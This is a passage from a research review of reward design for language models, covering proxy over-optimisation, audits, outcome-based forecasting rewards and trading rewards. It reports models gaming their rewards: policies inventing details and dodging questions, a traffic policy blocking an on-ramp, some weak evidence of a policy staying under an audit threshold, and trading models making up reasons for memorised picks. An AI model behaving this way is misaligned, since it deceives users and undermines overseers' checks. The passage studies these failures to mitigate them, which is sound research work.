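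Written feedback made the proxy much harder to exploit. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores was over-optimised within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the most heavily trained story proxy. In a smaller experiment, a proxy trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. This is likely because a critique identifies the problem, while a score of 62 could reflect a cliché, a hole in the plot or a weak ending. But the score-only proxy produced a number directly, whereas the others wrote an assessment first, so some of the advantage may come from that extra reasoning rather than the richer feedback.

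Over-optimisation was hard to reverse. New grading instructions generally didn't restore the proxy's original agreement with the expert, and the updated proxy sometimes gave nearly every story a top score, which left the policy little to learn from. Wolf and colleagues had the same problem when they continued training an over-optimised policy, and they attribute it to the policy's outputs becoming less varied. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy still produces, so a policy that has stopped writing good answers may never relearn them.

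Restarting from the original model avoids this problem. Wolf and colleagues found it the most reliable option, and Ye and Benton recovered the full gain for stories by restarting with a proxy from the second or third round. A first-round proxy, which had seen only critiques of the original model's stories, wasn't good enough. A developer can therefore discard a damaged policy but keep the critiques of its outputs, which show the proxy what to avoid.

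Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was Claude, an AI model whose scores served as both the training target and the final test. Recovering 100% of the gain therefore means satisfying Claude, which was instructed to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings. If Claude's taste were mistaken, models trained this way would learn the mistake more efficiently. Written reasons make some errors easier to spot. An annotator who defends the wrong leap-year answer with the four-year rule reveals a misconception that a preference label alone would hide, but someone who knows the full rule has to read the critique to catch it.

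### Auditing a sample of outputs

Wang and colleagues treat over-optimisation as what economists call rent-seeking, which means gaining income without creating anything of value. They put proxy and gold reward on the same scale and call the difference between them rent. They then calculate the share of the proxy gain that gold reward doesn't support:

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}.$$

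If proxy reward rises by 2 and gold reward by 1.2, 40% of the proxy gain is not matched by a gain in gold reward. By the end of reinforcement learning, this unmatched share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and reward model.

The policies learned to exploit whatever their reward model overrated. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about things that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained against it invented details in 97–100% of these tests, up from 83–95% before training. Another gave higher scores to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Policies trained against it left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10–21%. The policies didn't agree more often with users' wrong suggestions, because neither reward model gave much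 extra reward for doing so.

To counter this, Wang and colleagues audited some outputs during training. An output that escaped the audit received its proxy reward. An audited output received its gold reward, minus a fine for rent above a set tolerance. In three of the conditions, they kept the audit rate times the fine constant, so rare audits carried large fines and frequent audits small ones. Two AI judges from another model family then compared the trained policy's answers with those from before reinforcement learning:

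| Audits | Outputs audited | Fine per point of excess rent | Win rate | Unsupported share of proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| No fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Gold reward throughout | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | Below zero |

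Win rate is a fairer measure than gold reward here, because the audits made gold reward part of the training signal. Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. If an output has a gold reward of 1 and one point of excess rent, an audit leaves it with −4 under the mild fine and −49 under the severe one, so a few severe penalties can dominate a training update. A 5% audit rate was enough to produce most of the benefit.

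Targeted audits checked an output when its reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did. They had the highest win rate of the partial audits, but they also checked more outputs than planned and were no more effective per audit than random audits. Slightly more outputs than expected fell just below the score difference that triggered an audit. This is weak evidence that the policy was learning to avoid audits by staying under that threshold, which random audits don't have.

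The training run produced about 307,000 outputs, so auditing 5% of them takes about 15,000 gold scores. At Lambert's prices for human preference labels, that many judgements would cost $15,000 to $154,000. Careful audits would probably cost more, because the auditor must give a score comparable to the reward model's rather than just choose between two outputs.

Two cheaper remedies performed worse than no audits in this experiment. A penalty on length lowered the win rate to 60.4%. Using the lower score from two reward models of different families lowered it to 61.4% and made answers much longer. The second remedy also raised gold reward slightly, so the gold models' scores and the judges' verdicts conflict on whether it did harm.

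Auditing works only if the auditor is right. It could discourage invented details because the gold models scored them well below honest uncertainty. A human auditor who didn't check whether the Act existed might rate the invented answer as highly as the reward model did, and would then impose no fine. Because audits cover fewer outputs, a developer can give each auditor more time, better sources or a code interpreter. This can correct mistakes that annotators made because they were rushed, but not a misconception that the auditors share.

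### Repairing a hand-written reward

Preference labels can also correct a hand-written reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward and learn a correction to add to it. They train a policy on the current reward, then ask for preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. They use the labels to update the correction, then repeat the process.

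In the traffic task, the original reward was the average speed of the cars. The policy learned to block an on-ramp so that slower cars couldn't join the motorway. Suppose this behaviour earns 10 points and ordinary driving earns 6, but annotators prefer ordinary driving. Standard preference learning could fix the order by raising the 6 or lowering the 10. The repair method favours lowering the 10, because raising the 6 could also reward the reference policy's mediocre behaviour. Where the original reward already agrees with the labels, the method is designed to leave it unchanged.

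Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a simple gardening game. It matched or beat every alternative in all four and generally needed fewer labels than learning a reward from scratch. The repaired reward could still be over-optimised, as much longer training eventually made the insulin policy worse. They also prove that the policy will be at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing, but the proof assumes that the labels contain no errors and that annotators judge by regret.

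All the labels in these tests were simulated from the true reward. With human labels, the method could damage a correct reward, because it treats a disagreement between the labels and the reward as a fault in the reward. If annotators wrongly believed that a safe insulin dose was too high, the method would learn to penalise it. However, such mistakes can affect less of the reward than if it were learned entirely from labels, because the method keeps the hand-written reward wherever the labels give no reason to change it.

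### Checking against an outside measure

Agreement among annotators can't reveal a mistake they all share, and Afrin and Shihab prove the same for the scores of AI judges. If all five reward models on a panel score an answer 4, it may deserve a 4, or it may deserve a 1 and all five may have overrated it. The developer therefore needs a measure of quality from outside the panel.

If an outside measure scores an answer too low, every judge will appear to have overrated that answer, which looks the same as an error the judges share. Two outside measures with independent errors solve this. After removing any constant offset, researchers can subtract each measure from the judges' average score for each answer and multiply the two differences. A mistake in one measure affects only one of the differences, so these mistakes cancel out when the products are averaged over many answers. An error shared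 by the judges remains because it affects both differences.

Independent measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had kept out of the panel. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems, where a program could compare each final answer with the known solution. On open-ended prompts, which had no such check, the correlation was −0.21, meaning the models tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

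## Rewards taken from real or simulated outcomes

Some decisions can be judged by what happens next. If a model forecasts rain for tomorrow, a rain gauge can show whether it was right, without more human judges. Outcome-grounded feedback turns such a result into a reward. This avoids the annotator's blind spots, but results depend partly on luck, and many take months to arrive.

### How a result becomes a number

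In programming, the reward can be 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. The result arrives within seconds, and rerunning the code nearly always gives the same result. But the reward is only as good as the tests, as Wen and colleagues' two easy tests showed.

Forecasts need a different rule, because a forecast is a probability and the event either happens or doesn't. The usual choice is the Brier score,

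$$(p - y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Since training maximises reward, developers use the negative of the score.

Suppose a model gives rain an 80% chance. It scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if it rains and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it stays dry. If the real chance of rain is 70%, this forecast scores $0.7 \times 0.04 + 0.3 \times 0.64 = 0.22$ on average. A forecast of 70% averages 0.21, and a forecast of 100% averages 0.30. In general, if the real chance is $q$, the average score is

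$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is zero only when the forecast equals the real chance, so honest forecasts score best in the long run. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

On a single day, the worse forecast often scores better by luck. When the real chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 100% beats a forecast of 70% on the seven days in ten when it rains. It loses overall only because it does so much worse on the three dry days.

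### One result against one expert

Suppose a developer wants to label which of two investment strategies is better. Strategy A beats strategy B by 2 points a year on average, but the yearly difference varies with a standard deviation of 10. If the differences are normally distributed and the years are independent, the average over $n$ years has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{n}$. It favours A with probability

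$$\Phi\left(\frac{2}{10/\sqrt{n}}\right) = \Phi(0.2\sqrt{n}),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

| Independent years | Chance that the label picks A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 7 | 70% |
| 25 | 84% |
| 100 | 98% |

An outcome label based on one year's result is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. An expert who is right on 70% of such pairs is more accurate than the outcome label until about the seventh year. If A's advantage were only 1 point, the outcome label would need four times as many years to reach the same accuracy, although the expert would probably find that pair harder too.

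Polling more experts helps if their errors are independent. A majority vote of five would then be as accurate as 25 years of results, and a majority vote of 23 would be as accurate as 100 years. But suppose a popular theory misleads every expert on the same 20% of pairs, and each expert is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each is still right on 70% of pairs overall, but a majority vote of five is right on only 79%, and no panel can exceed 80%, which is slightly less accurate than 18 years of results.

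Developers use simulators to avoid waiting 18 years for a label. The luck in each simulated run can be independent, and a comparison over 100 one-year runs identifies the better strategy 98% of the time if the simulator is accurate. Suppose it leaves out trading costs, and A's frequent trades cost 3 points a year more than B's. A is then 1 point a year worse than B in reality, but the comparison still favours A 98% of the time. Adding more runs makes the wrong label more likely. Real results can share errors too. If a developer compares every pair of strategies over the same boom year, the labels will favour whichever strategies took more risk.

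Noisy outcome labels can still be useful if there are enough of them. One-year labels are wrong 42% of the time. Compared with labels from an expert who errs at random 30% of the time, a developer needs about six times as many of them to detect a preference. One-year results are therefore the better source only if they are much cheaper or if the expert's errors are systematic.

### Asking people after they see the consequences

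Showing people outcomes can also improve their judgements. Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to predict where it will lead, and the advice can distort that prediction. For example, a shopping assistant might get a high rating by claiming that a product has a feature it lacks. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback.

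In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping assistants. Each training comparison went as follows:

1. A simulated customer with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products. The assistant can see every feature, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the purchase meets the requirement.
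4. The customer compares this service with another assistant's and picks the better one.

The comparison condition, ordinary RLHF, skipped the third step. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and the outcomes. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

Liang and colleagues also computed each customer's true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $800 when a suitable product costs $600 gets 0.75. Satisfaction rose with training on immediate feedback, but true utility fell below zero, while both rose with training on hindsight feedback.

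Two hundred people tested two trained assistants in 10 shopping scenarios, with half using each assistant. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
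|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before buyers learned the outcome of their purchases, they rated the two assistants about the same. Learning the outcome widened the gap between the ratings to more than one point.

This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters when an assistant knows something the user doesn't, but the size of the effect may not carry over to other kinds of advice. The 200 participants were assigned a requirement and judged a small set of prewritten replies. The consequences of career advice are also much harder to simulate than whether a product has 8K resolution. The training labels came from a language model rather than people.

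Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate. The model that simulates the outcome isn't given the assistant's statements, so the assistant can't earn a higher reward by making a product sound better than it is. But it can still learn to recommend products whose simulated outcomes are too favorable. If the simulations wrongly showed cheap refurbished laptops lasting as long as new ones, hindsight training would teach the assistant to recommend them.

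### Training on resolved forecasts

Forecasts can be scored without an evaluator by comparing them with what happened. *OpenForecaster*, a post about training forecasting models, notes that future events would take weeks to give a useful signal. Developers therefore use events that happened after a language model's training data ends, so they know the outcomes but the model doesn't. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generate questions about such events automatically from daily news in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. The model may read only material from before the forecast date, because a single later article can reveal the answer.

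Outcomes can also produce preference labels. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two 14-billion-parameter models write pairs of analyses with different forecasts for more than 9,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. If the event didn't happen, an analysis that forecast a 4% chance was preferred to one that forecast 8%. The researchers then trained each model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, and trained a control version on the same analyses with the labels shuffled at random.

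| Model | Original | Shuffled labels | Outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

These are Brier scores on 2,300 later questions. In the control, Phi-4 improved a little even with meaningless labels, perhaps by picking up recent news from the training text, so the outcomes account for the remaining two-thirds of its gain. They account for all of DeepSeek's. Both models finished with about the same score as the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.196.

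Ranking forecasts by closeness is flawed because it ignores how much closer the winner was. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 100% beats a forecast of 70% in seven comparisons out of ten, and its occasional large misses count no more than its narrow wins. This may explain why DeepSeek's results became more extreme. The share of forecasts that missed by 22 points or less rose from 23% to 33%, but the share that missed by more than 71 points also rose, from 7.5% to 8.5%.

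The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the policy makes several attempts at one question, and training strengthens the attempts that beat the group's average reward. The standard version also divides each attempt's lead by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose the policy makes two forecasts for an event with a real chance of 70%, one of 70% and one of 100%:

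| Result | Reward for 70% | Reward for 100% | Lead of the 100% forecast over the average | Lead divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.09 | 0 | +0.045 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen (30%) | −0.49 | −1 | −0.255 | −1 |
| Long-run average | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.045 | +0.4 |

The division makes a large loss count the same as a small gain, so training encourages the reckless forecast even though the underlying score is proper. Without the division, training would discourage that forecast.

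In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found that 39.3% of a model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with standard GRPO, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, only 7.9% were that extreme, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such text and for missing explanations. They also showed the model each question only once, in date order, because a second pass let it memorise the answers.

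Their best version trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 generated ones. They tested it on 1,265 later questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. The trained model beat o1, a much larger model, but was still far less accurate than the market. Some of its lead over o1 may come from combining seven forecasts, since an earlier version trained only on the Polymarket questions scored 0.199 without combining forecasts.

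The choice of scoring rule makes a modest difference. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b with five proper scoring rules, keeping everything else fixed. On 965 new questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.186 (lower is better), and the trained versions scored between 0.165 and 0.173. Answering every question with the overall rate of "yes" results, 28.5%, would score 0.204. The Brier reward gave the best Brier score, while a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, gave the lowest calibration error. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences between rules are uncertain.

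These experiments all used past events, but *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on events that hadn't happened yet. At 8 p.m. each day, the system gave an AI agent 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The agent had to search the web before it answered. The system stored the searches and forecasts, looked up the results the following evening, computed Brier rewards and updated the model. After eight days, three small open models had generally become more accurate and better calibrated.

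This removes the risk that answers leak into old questions, but the system discarded an average of 35.65% of questions because it couldn't find a result by the deadline. If postponed or slowly reported events tend to end differently from the rest, the remaining rewards are biased. Training on one-day questions also teaches the agents little about predicting events months ahead. And since the agents could look up betting odds, some of the improvement may have come from learning to find other people's forecasts.

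Training on outcomes clearly improves a given model's forecasts, but the best results haven't required it. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, reports that the most successful approach in tournaments up to then combined a general-purpose model with careful information gathering. As far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast.

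### Final results or market prices

Developers can also reward a forecast before the event resolves, based on how close it is to the current price on a prediction market. For example, a price of 65 cents for a contract that pays $1 only if the event happens implies a 65% chance. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether the market price or the eventual outcome works better as a target.

One reason to use prices is that a single result is noisy. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of forecasting whether a die will land on six. The right forecast is one in six, but on any roll the forecast that earns the highest reward is either 0% or 100%.

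To measure the damage from random outcomes, Levy trained three versions of a small model on school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. The first was rewarded for getting close to the correct answer. For the second, Levy treated each answer as a probability and rewarded closeness to a random result, so a problem with the answer 40 had a target of 100 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise. The third was rewarded only for using the right format. The first version solved about 75% of the problems, the second 65% and the third 67.5%. Levy concludes that the random targets actively harmed the model. The evidence for harm is thin, because the second version scored only about 2.5 points below the third, and its results varied by about that much between runs. But the model clearly learned much less from the random targets than from the correct answers.

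Levy trained models on the prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest questions about real events. Their forecasts ended up closer to market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Models that Levy trained on final results ended up answering 50% to every question. Neither finding settles the dispute. The first measures agreement with prices, which the training rewarded, so it doesn't show that the forecasts were more accurate. The second came from a different set-up, in which models had to look up information in old versions of Wikipedia articles. In a note from October 2026, Levy acknowledges that the training divided rewards by their spread and that this weakens the results for outcome-based training.

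The blog post *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, which appears to be by Levy, argues for training forecasting models on final results rather than market prices. Its author had trained on market prices for an Oxford thesis and found that the gains carried over poorly to other questions. A likely reason is that busy markets attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learns to find a good forecast online instead of making its own. The author then switched to final results and gave the model search and data tools that returned only information from before the forecast date. After this training, which cost a few thousand dollars, an open model, DeepSeek V3.1, outperformed much larger commercial models on 100 past tournament questions. The new tools and the larger model probably explain much of the improvement, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of changing the target.

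*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) describes the choice between final results and market prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. Final results are correct but noisy. Market prices are much steadier, but they may reflect thin trading, herding or traders' mistakes.

Whether market prices or final results make the better training target depends on the amount of data. Suppose an event has a real chance of 70% and the market price implies 65%. A model that copies the price has a squared error of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, however many prices it trains on. A model that averages the results of $N$ comparable events has an expected squared error of $0.7 \times 0.3/N$, which falls to 0.0025 at $N = 84$, so final results are the better target above 84 events. If the price were off by only 1 point, that threshold would be 2,100 events. Prices therefore suit small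 experiments on busy markets, while final results suit large training runs and questions that few people bet on.

Some evidence suggests that prediction market prices could be more accurate. When Turtel, Franklin and colleagues simulated bets against Polymarket, their trained model made $52 on $433 of stakes, nearly all of it on questions the market priced between 40% and 60%.

A third target reduces the noise without relying on traders. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. They rewarded it for matching how often teams in similar positions had won. If 78 of 100 such teams won, the target is 78%, with a standard error of about 4 points, whereas a single game can only give 0% or 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way became as well calibrated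 as the betting market, but a simple statistical table reached the same Brier score, so the language model added little here. The method also needs many comparable cases, which are easy to find in football but not for a question such as whether a particular ceasefire will hold.

### When a lucky result rewards bad reasoning

A forecasting model usually writes out its reasoning before giving a probability. The reward depends only on the final number, but training normally makes the entire text either more or less likely. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of winning late in a game. Most of the model's attempts cite the score and the clock and forecast 10%, while one argues that the team will win through fighting spirit and forecasts 60%. If the team wins by luck, training makes the model more likely to argue from fighting spirit and less likely to use the sound reasoning.

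Over enough games, sound arguments should receive higher rewards on average, because the 60% forecast scores poorly in the other 90% of games. But a model may see a rare kind of question only once, and Xu and colleagues suggest that training on a single result can encourage explanations that fit the outcome rather than the evidence available at the time. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the forecast follows from the reasoning, so a model can learn to give accurate forecasts with unrelated explanations.

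Singh and colleagues report that rewarding single results failed in their football task, partly because training corrupted the model's written reasoning. They fixed this in two ways. In one version, the model gave a probability without any reasoning. In the other, the model wrote out its reasoning but the training updates applied only to the probability, and its forecasts still followed from that reasoning.

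This failure doesn't always occur. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues also rewarded only the final probability and let training change the reasoning, but their model still made better forecasts on new questions. They didn't test whether the reasoning supported those forecasts, so the model could have become more accurate while its explanations got worse. That would matter to anyone who uses the explanations to decide whether to trust a forecast.

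Another remedy is to reward the reasoning directly. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes systems that score the research behind a forecast against written criteria. These scores can be assigned on the day of the forecast, and they can reward a well-supported forecast that turns out wrong. But the reward then depends again on the reliability of whoever judges the reasoning.

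## Expert judgement and market profit as rewards in simulated finance

The reward for an investment decision can come from an experienced investor, who can judge it the same day, or from a program that waits and calculates the profit. Because prices are well recorded, a developer can replay years of trading in minutes and calculate the profit from any decision a model makes. But luck plays a large part in each result, and a replayed market doesn't react to the model's trades.

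### Training on investors' labels

Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes how researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater trained a model to sort documents the way the fund's investors do. Three of the six tasks were about relevance: whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. The other three were finding where boilerplate begins in a document, finding where it begins in an email, and separating one-off analysis from text that recurs in every issue.

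Accuracy here means the share of documents that a model labelled the same way the investors did. Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% with a plain description of each task, and in the mid-70s after experts rewrote the instructions. The best of these models reached 78.2%. One rewrite split relevant articles into interesting and uninteresting ones, because a small company's stock market debut is financial news but matters little to someone who invests based on the state of whole economies.

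The researchers first bought training labels from vendors whose annotators weren't experts. Models trained on these labels did poorly, and the labels were often wrong. Having investors relabel everything would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels, had it label the same documents, and sent investors only the documents where the two labels differed. They reasoned that if a model can't reproduce a label it trained on, either the case is hard or the label is wrong. Like the Cleanlab tool, this check can miss systematic label errors. If the vendors' annotators had marked every stock market debut as interesting, investors might never have seen those documents.

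Training raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-235B from 44.8% to 84.7%. It made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best commercial model and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Some of the gain came from the training method rather than the corrected labels. A standard reinforcement-learning method reached 73.5%, and changes to it, such as alternating between tasks from one batch to the next, added the rest. The researchers don't report the final method's accuracy with uncorrected vendor labels, so the investors' contribution is hard to isolate.

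The 84.7% measures agreement with Bridgewater's investors, not whether the documents they picked out helped anyone make money. That distinction hardly matters for finding boilerplate, but it could matter for central bank documents, because interest rates later rise or fall and a developer could check which documents had signalled the change. If the investors dismissed a speech that foreshadowed a rate cut, the model would have to dismiss it too to be marked correct. The post also doesn't say how often two investors agree with each other, so some of the remaining 15% may be disagreement among investors.

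### Whether good judgement shows up in returns

Labels on trades would be more useful if the people giving them could predict returns. Even for a skilled investor, that is hard to establish. Suppose an investor picks the better of two stocks, and the investor's forecasts have a correlation of $\rho$ with some measure of how good each stock is. If both are normally distributed and the stocks are independent, the investor is right with probability

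$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Now suppose the forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the stocks' true prospects, meaning the average return each would give if the same period could be run many times. True prospects explain little of what happens in any one period, so suppose their correlation with actual returns is 0.1. The forecasts then have a correlation of $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ with actual returns:

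| What counts as the better stock | Correlation with the forecasts | How often the investor is right |
|---|---|---|
| The one with better true prospects | 0.5 | 66.7% |
| The one that earned more | 0.05 | 51.6% |

Both rows describe the same investor, who is right two times in three about which stock is the better bet but looks barely better than a coin flip when judged by results. After 500 picks, this investor would still have about a one-in-four chance of a success rate below 50%. The expected lead over chance would reach two standard errors after about 4,000 independent picks.

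An investor's record over a few hundred trades, good or poor, is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of their labels. The Bridgewater study doesn't show whether its investors' labels are accurate, since it has no record of their predictions. Using market profit as the reward doesn't require assuming that anyone can predict returns, but that reward includes all the luck shown in the second row.

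### Computing a reward from one trade

In the simplest market reward, the model earns whatever its trade earned. Most researchers subtract the return of the whole market, because otherwise nearly any purchase looks wise in a rising market. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, tried a detailed version of this in an early model called Trading-R0. The model read news, company accounts and price data about a stock and chose one of five actions. The reward then took five steps:

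1. Give the action a strength, $s$, from −2 for "strong sell" through 0 for "hold" to +2 for "strong buy".
2. After a fixed period, subtract the market's return from the stock's. The result is the excess return, $e$.
3. Turn the size of the excess return into a number $m$ between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 at a chosen limit, so that a few huge price moves don't dominate training.
4. Use two thresholds to decide what strength the move deserved, $I$, which is 0, 1 or 2.
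5. Reward actions in the right direction, with a deduction for the wrong strength and another for the cost of trading.

If $b$ is the largest possible reward and $\kappa$ the cost of trading, an action in the right direction earns

$$b\left(1 - \frac{\big||s| - I\big|}{2}\right)m - \kappa.$$

"Hold" has its own rule. It earns a reward if the excess return was close to zero and a growing penalty if it wasn't.

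Suppose a stock rises from $100 to $104 while the market rises 1%. Measured in logarithms, as Xiao and colleagues do, the excess return is 2.9%. They don't give values for the settings, so this example assumes a largest reward of 1, a trading cost of 0.05 and a limit of 5%, which makes $m$ about 0.59. Moves above 1% deserve a strength of 1 and moves above 4% a strength of 2. "Hold" is right for moves of up to 1%, and mistakes count one and a half times as much as successes:

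| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Buy | 0.54 |
| Strong buy | 0.24 |
| Hold | −0.72 |
| Sell | −0.93 |

"Strong buy" earns less than "buy" because the price move was too small to justify a strong buy. The last row follows the written description of the penalty because the formula printed for wrong-direction actions repeats the one for right-direction actions. If the market had risen 6% over the same period, the stock would have lagged the market, and buying it would have been penalized even though it made $4 a share.

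Trading-R0 failed, though apparently not because of this formula. Xiao and colleagues had combined the formula with rewards for presentation, such as having the right number of sections. During training, the model swung between satisfying the formula and satisfying the presentation rewards, and some outputs had perfect headings and bullet points but a meaningless or missing analysis.

The final model, Trading-R1, learned presentation, evidence and decisions in separate stages, and its decision reward no longer subtracted the market's return. The researchers scored each stock by combining its price changes over 3, 7 and 15 days, each divided by its recent volatility. They labelled the top 15% of scores "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", the next 38% "hold", the next 12% "sell" and the bottom 3% "strong sell". The model received 1 point for matching the label, 0.75 for the right direction with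 the wrong strength, and as little as −2.25 for choosing the opposite extreme.

This reward may not have done what Xiao and colleagues intended, for two reasons. They say that wrongly optimistic calls receive the heaviest penalty, but in the printed table, as labelled, that penalty falls on wrongly pessimistic ones. More seriously, they say the labels use future returns, but their pseudocode compares each day's price with the price several days earlier. If the real code did the same, the model was rewarded for recognising a trend already visible in its input.

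### When luck earns the reward

The similarly named *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested profit as the only reward. It trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick Chinese stocks from daily news summaries of about 30,000 tokens. The reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus the market index's return and 0.3% for trading costs.

Training on profit alone raised the model's return in a later four-month test from 32.6% to 37.6%, but it also raised the rate of invented claims in the model's explanations from 1.9% to 22.5%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised which stocks did well during the training period and made up reasons for choosing them, which the reward did nothing to discourage.

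Their remedy is to check the reasoning before granting the full reward. A program first finds the news passages that mention the chosen stocks. A language model then scores whether the passages support the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the passages support the decision. The average of these three scores, $s$, runs from 0 to 1.

Simply multiplying the return by $s$ backfires. A loss of 4 points with perfect reasoning would count as −4, but with worthless reasoning it would count as 0, so the model could escape its losses by reasoning badly. When Sun and colleagues tried this, the average reasoning score was 0.71 on profitable decisions and 0.58 on losing ones. They therefore multiplied gains by $0.5 + s$ and losses by $2 - s$:

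| Result of the trade | Reward with sound reasoning ($s = 1$) | Reward with unsupported reasoning ($s = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 4 points | 6 | 2 |
| Loss of 4 points | −4 | −8 |
| Average if both are equally likely | +1 | −3 |

Sound reasoning now gets a higher reward whether the trade wins or loses, but the bottom row shows a side effect. A trade that is equally likely to gain or lose 4 points makes no profit on average, yet its average reward is +1 if the model argues for it well. If the trade could gain or lose 20 points, the average reward would be +5. The formula therefore rewards well-argued gambles, and rewards bigger ones more. Sun and colleagues trained with GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread, and this probably weakens the incentive.

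They also tested a simpler reward that added $2s$ to the return. All the trained versions learned only from Chinese stocks, and the researchers then tested them on American ones as well:

| Version | Return, China | Invented claims, China | Return, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | – | 10.4% |
| Before training | 32.6% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Profit only | 37.6% | 22.5% | 12.6% |
| Profit plus a fixed bonus for reasoning | 39.4% | 0.4% | 11.4% |
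| Profit multiplied according to reasoning | 37.8% | 0.1% | 15.3% |

Checking the reasoning clearly fixed the explanations in the Chinese test, but the evidence that it improved investing is much weaker. In the US, the untrained model earned more than all three trained versions, although its lead over the best of them is well within the variation between runs. The reasoning scores are also slightly generous, because the model was trained partly to score well on them.

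The returns look less impressive after adjusting for risk. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a safe interest rate by its volatility. The Chinese index had a ratio of 3.3, while none of the trained versions exceeded 3.1, and the US index also had a higher ratio than all of them. The test period was short, too. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model beat the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost 10 percentage points in China, which probably reflects luck and risk more than skill.

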